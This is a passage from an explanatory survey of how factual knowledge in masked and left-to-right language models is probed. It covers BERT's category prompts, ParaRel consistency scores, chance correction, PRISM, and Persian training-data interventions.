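Adding "is a" to the singular prompts more than doubled BERT's accuracy, so BERT was using the stated relation and not only the noun. Adding "are" to the plural prompts raised accuracy by only 4 points. BERT ranked "trees" first for "cars are ___", and of the nouns it got right in the singular, it got only a little over half right in both forms. If success on the two forms were unrelated, we would expect BERT to get both right for 29.8 percent of nouns, which is not much lower than the actual 36.6 percent. Word2vec, which doesn't read the sentence at all, did better than BERT at getting both forms right.

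Ravichander and colleagues conclude that BERT's success doesn't come from a general grasp of categories. When Wikipedia contained the exact statement that a noun "is a" member of its category, accuracy was 78.3 percent, well above the average, so BERT may have been repeating sentences from its training data. But some of the failures on plural nouns could come from the template. "Cars are ___" invites an adjective such as "expensive", so the nine categories may all have had very low probabilities, which would make their ranking less reliable.

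### Agreement across paraphrases

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) extended this idea to whole sentences with ParaRel, a set of 328 templates for 38 LAMA relations. They collected paraphrases from LAMA, Jiang and colleagues' templates and Wikipedia, and wrote some themselves. Graduate students checked the pairs that the researchers considered paraphrases and agreed that 95.5 percent of them were.

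For the 31 relations with one correct answer per subject, the model chooses among the relation's gold answers. If a relation has $n$ templates and $D$ is its set of facts, then

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\frac{\text{pairs of templates with the same answer for } d}{n(n-1)/2}$$

When asked for the maker of the Nissan Livina Geniss, BERT-large answered "Nissan" with the template "is produced by" and "Renault" with two other templates. One of the three pairs of templates gives matching answers, so consistency over these templates is 33 percent, but the matching answer, "Renault", is wrong.

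Elazar and colleagues tested several sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, three masked language models. The table shows four of them, in percent.

| Model | Right with LAMA's template | Right with at least one template | Right with every template | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.8 | 63.0 | 27.0 | 58.5 |
| BERT-large | 48.1 | 65.7 | 29.5 | 61.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 60.1 | 22.5 | 56.3 |
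| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7 | 58.8 | 23.8 | 52.1 |
| Most common answer | 23.1 | 23.2 | 23.1 | 100 |

High consistency doesn't show that a model knows the facts, as the last row illustrates. A program that always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent, and it gets 23.1 percent of the facts right with every template. BERT-large beats it by only 6.4 points on that measure. BERT-large's consistency also varies between relations, from 44 percent for "owned by" to 92 percent for "capital of".

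Elazar and colleagues also tried to make BERT-base more consistent by training it with a penalty for differences between its predictions for paraphrases. They trained it on three relations and tested it on 25 others. Consistency rose from 58.2 to 64.0 percent, and the share of facts it got right with every template rose from 27.3 to 33.2 percent. When they left out the ordinary masked-word training that accompanied the penalty, consistency reached 80.8 percent but accuracy fell to 16.9 percent, because the model had become more consistent mostly by giving the same wrong answers across paraphrases.

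The figures above are for English. Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, translated ParaRel into 45 languages. They found that the multilingual models mBERT and XLM-R were about as consistent as BERT in English but considerably less consistent in the other languages.

### Why a score can be too high and too low at once

Lucky guesses make a score too high, and awkward templates make it too low. Both errors can occur in the same test because they affect different items.

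Suppose a model has learned 30 of 100 facts. With a given template, it answers 20 of those correctly and misses the other ten, and it correctly guesses 12 of the 70 facts it hasn't learned. Its score of 32 percent is close to the true figure of 30, but 12 of the 32 correct answers are guesses, and ten of the 68 wrong answers are for facts it has learned. A better template could recover those ten, and a filter like LAMA-UHN's could remove many of the 12 guesses, but neither would show that the other error was absent.

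The correction for chance, $(a-g)/(1-g)$, works here too, where $a$ is the accuracy and $g$ is the share of correct guesses among the items the model doesn't recall. In the example, $g$ is 12 out of 80, or 15 percent, and the corrected score is 20 percent. The correction can't recover the hidden facts, and in practice nobody knows $g$. The frequency baseline is one estimate of it, but a model that also uses names can guess better, and one that doesn't know the test's answer frequencies can guess worse.

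On ParaRel, BERT-large counts as knowing 65.7 percent of the facts if one correct template is enough, and 29.5 percent if all of them must succeed. The looser count gives the model many chances to be right by luck, since relations have more than eight templates on average. The stricter count rejects a fact because of one bad template, yet still accepts common answers that the model would give for any subject. So neither figure is a true upper or lower limit on what the model knows. Elazar and colleagues infer that the model lacks many of the 34.3 percent of facts it got wrong with every template, which is reasonable but not certain, since a different template might have worked.

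*BERT-kNN* (2020) adds a search of Wikipedia to BERT and gains about 10 points on LAMA. It argues that BERT's knowledge is "mainly based on guessing", because BERT was trained on Wikipedia and still couldn't recall what the search found. This is good evidence about the facts BERT missed, but weak evidence about whether it knew the ones it got right.

### Separating recall from guesswork

*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) presents PRISM, a method for sorting individual answers by how the model reached them. A model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned where the author was born or because her name sounds Swedish. PRISM builds a separate test set for each model, with examples of four kinds of prediction: exact recall of a fact, heuristics such as the sound of a name, guesswork, and ordinary text completion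 that involves no particular fact.

They then examined which parts of the models mattered for each kind of answer. Each layer of a modern language model contains a small network, called an MLP, that processes the vector at each position separately. For exact recall, the MLPs in the middle layers mattered most, as earlier studies had found. For answers based on heuristics or guesswork, late MLPs at the last position of the prompt were critical. This is evidence that the models process these kinds of answers differently, and that studies which mix all correct answers together may misdescribe how recall works. The prompts were in the form used for left-to-right models, ending where the answer begins, so the result may not apply to BERT, which fills in blanks.

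Another approach is to control the model's training text. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model can use facts from English when tested in Persian. The researchers took a 572-million-parameter left-to-right model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text with chosen facts removed. The test has 500 facts with five possible answers each, scored by ranking whole sentences. In the easy version, the four wrong options are picked at random from the answers to other items of the same relation. In the hard version, they are close alternatives, such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace.

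| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian, hard options (%) | Random options (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| Full text | 46.6 | 61.6 |
| Random sentences removed | 47.2 | 61.4 |
| Sentences with both subject and answer removed | 40.0 | 54.2 |
| All sentences with the subject removed | 32.4 | 42.4 |

Removing random sentences from the training text, but keeping all those that mentioned the subjects or answers, barely changed accuracy. Removing a similar amount of text about the subjects lowered accuracy by 14 points with hard options. That drop is much stronger evidence of learned facts than a high score would be, because it shows that accuracy depended on the training text about those subjects.

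Deleting only the sentences that contain both the subject and the answer was not enough. Oji and colleagues think the model still picked up facts from neighbouring sentences. Studies that count how often two names share a sentence may therefore miss some of the text a model can learn from.

Without any Persian sentences about the subjects, the model still got 42.4 percent right with random options. Some of these correct answers came from English, but many seem to come from cues in the names. Among the Persian-related facts that the model got right in English, it got 55.2 percent right in Persian with random options and 25.0 percent with hard ones. The 25.0 percent figure is rough because it covers only about 24 facts, but we would expect a drop like this if a Persian name is enough to pick out the only Iranian city on a list.

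Running the same test on BERT would require training one copy without the sentences about the chosen subjects and another without an equal number of random sentences. Facts that only the second copy gets right would be the most likely cases of recall, especially if that copy also chooses the correct answers over close alternatives.
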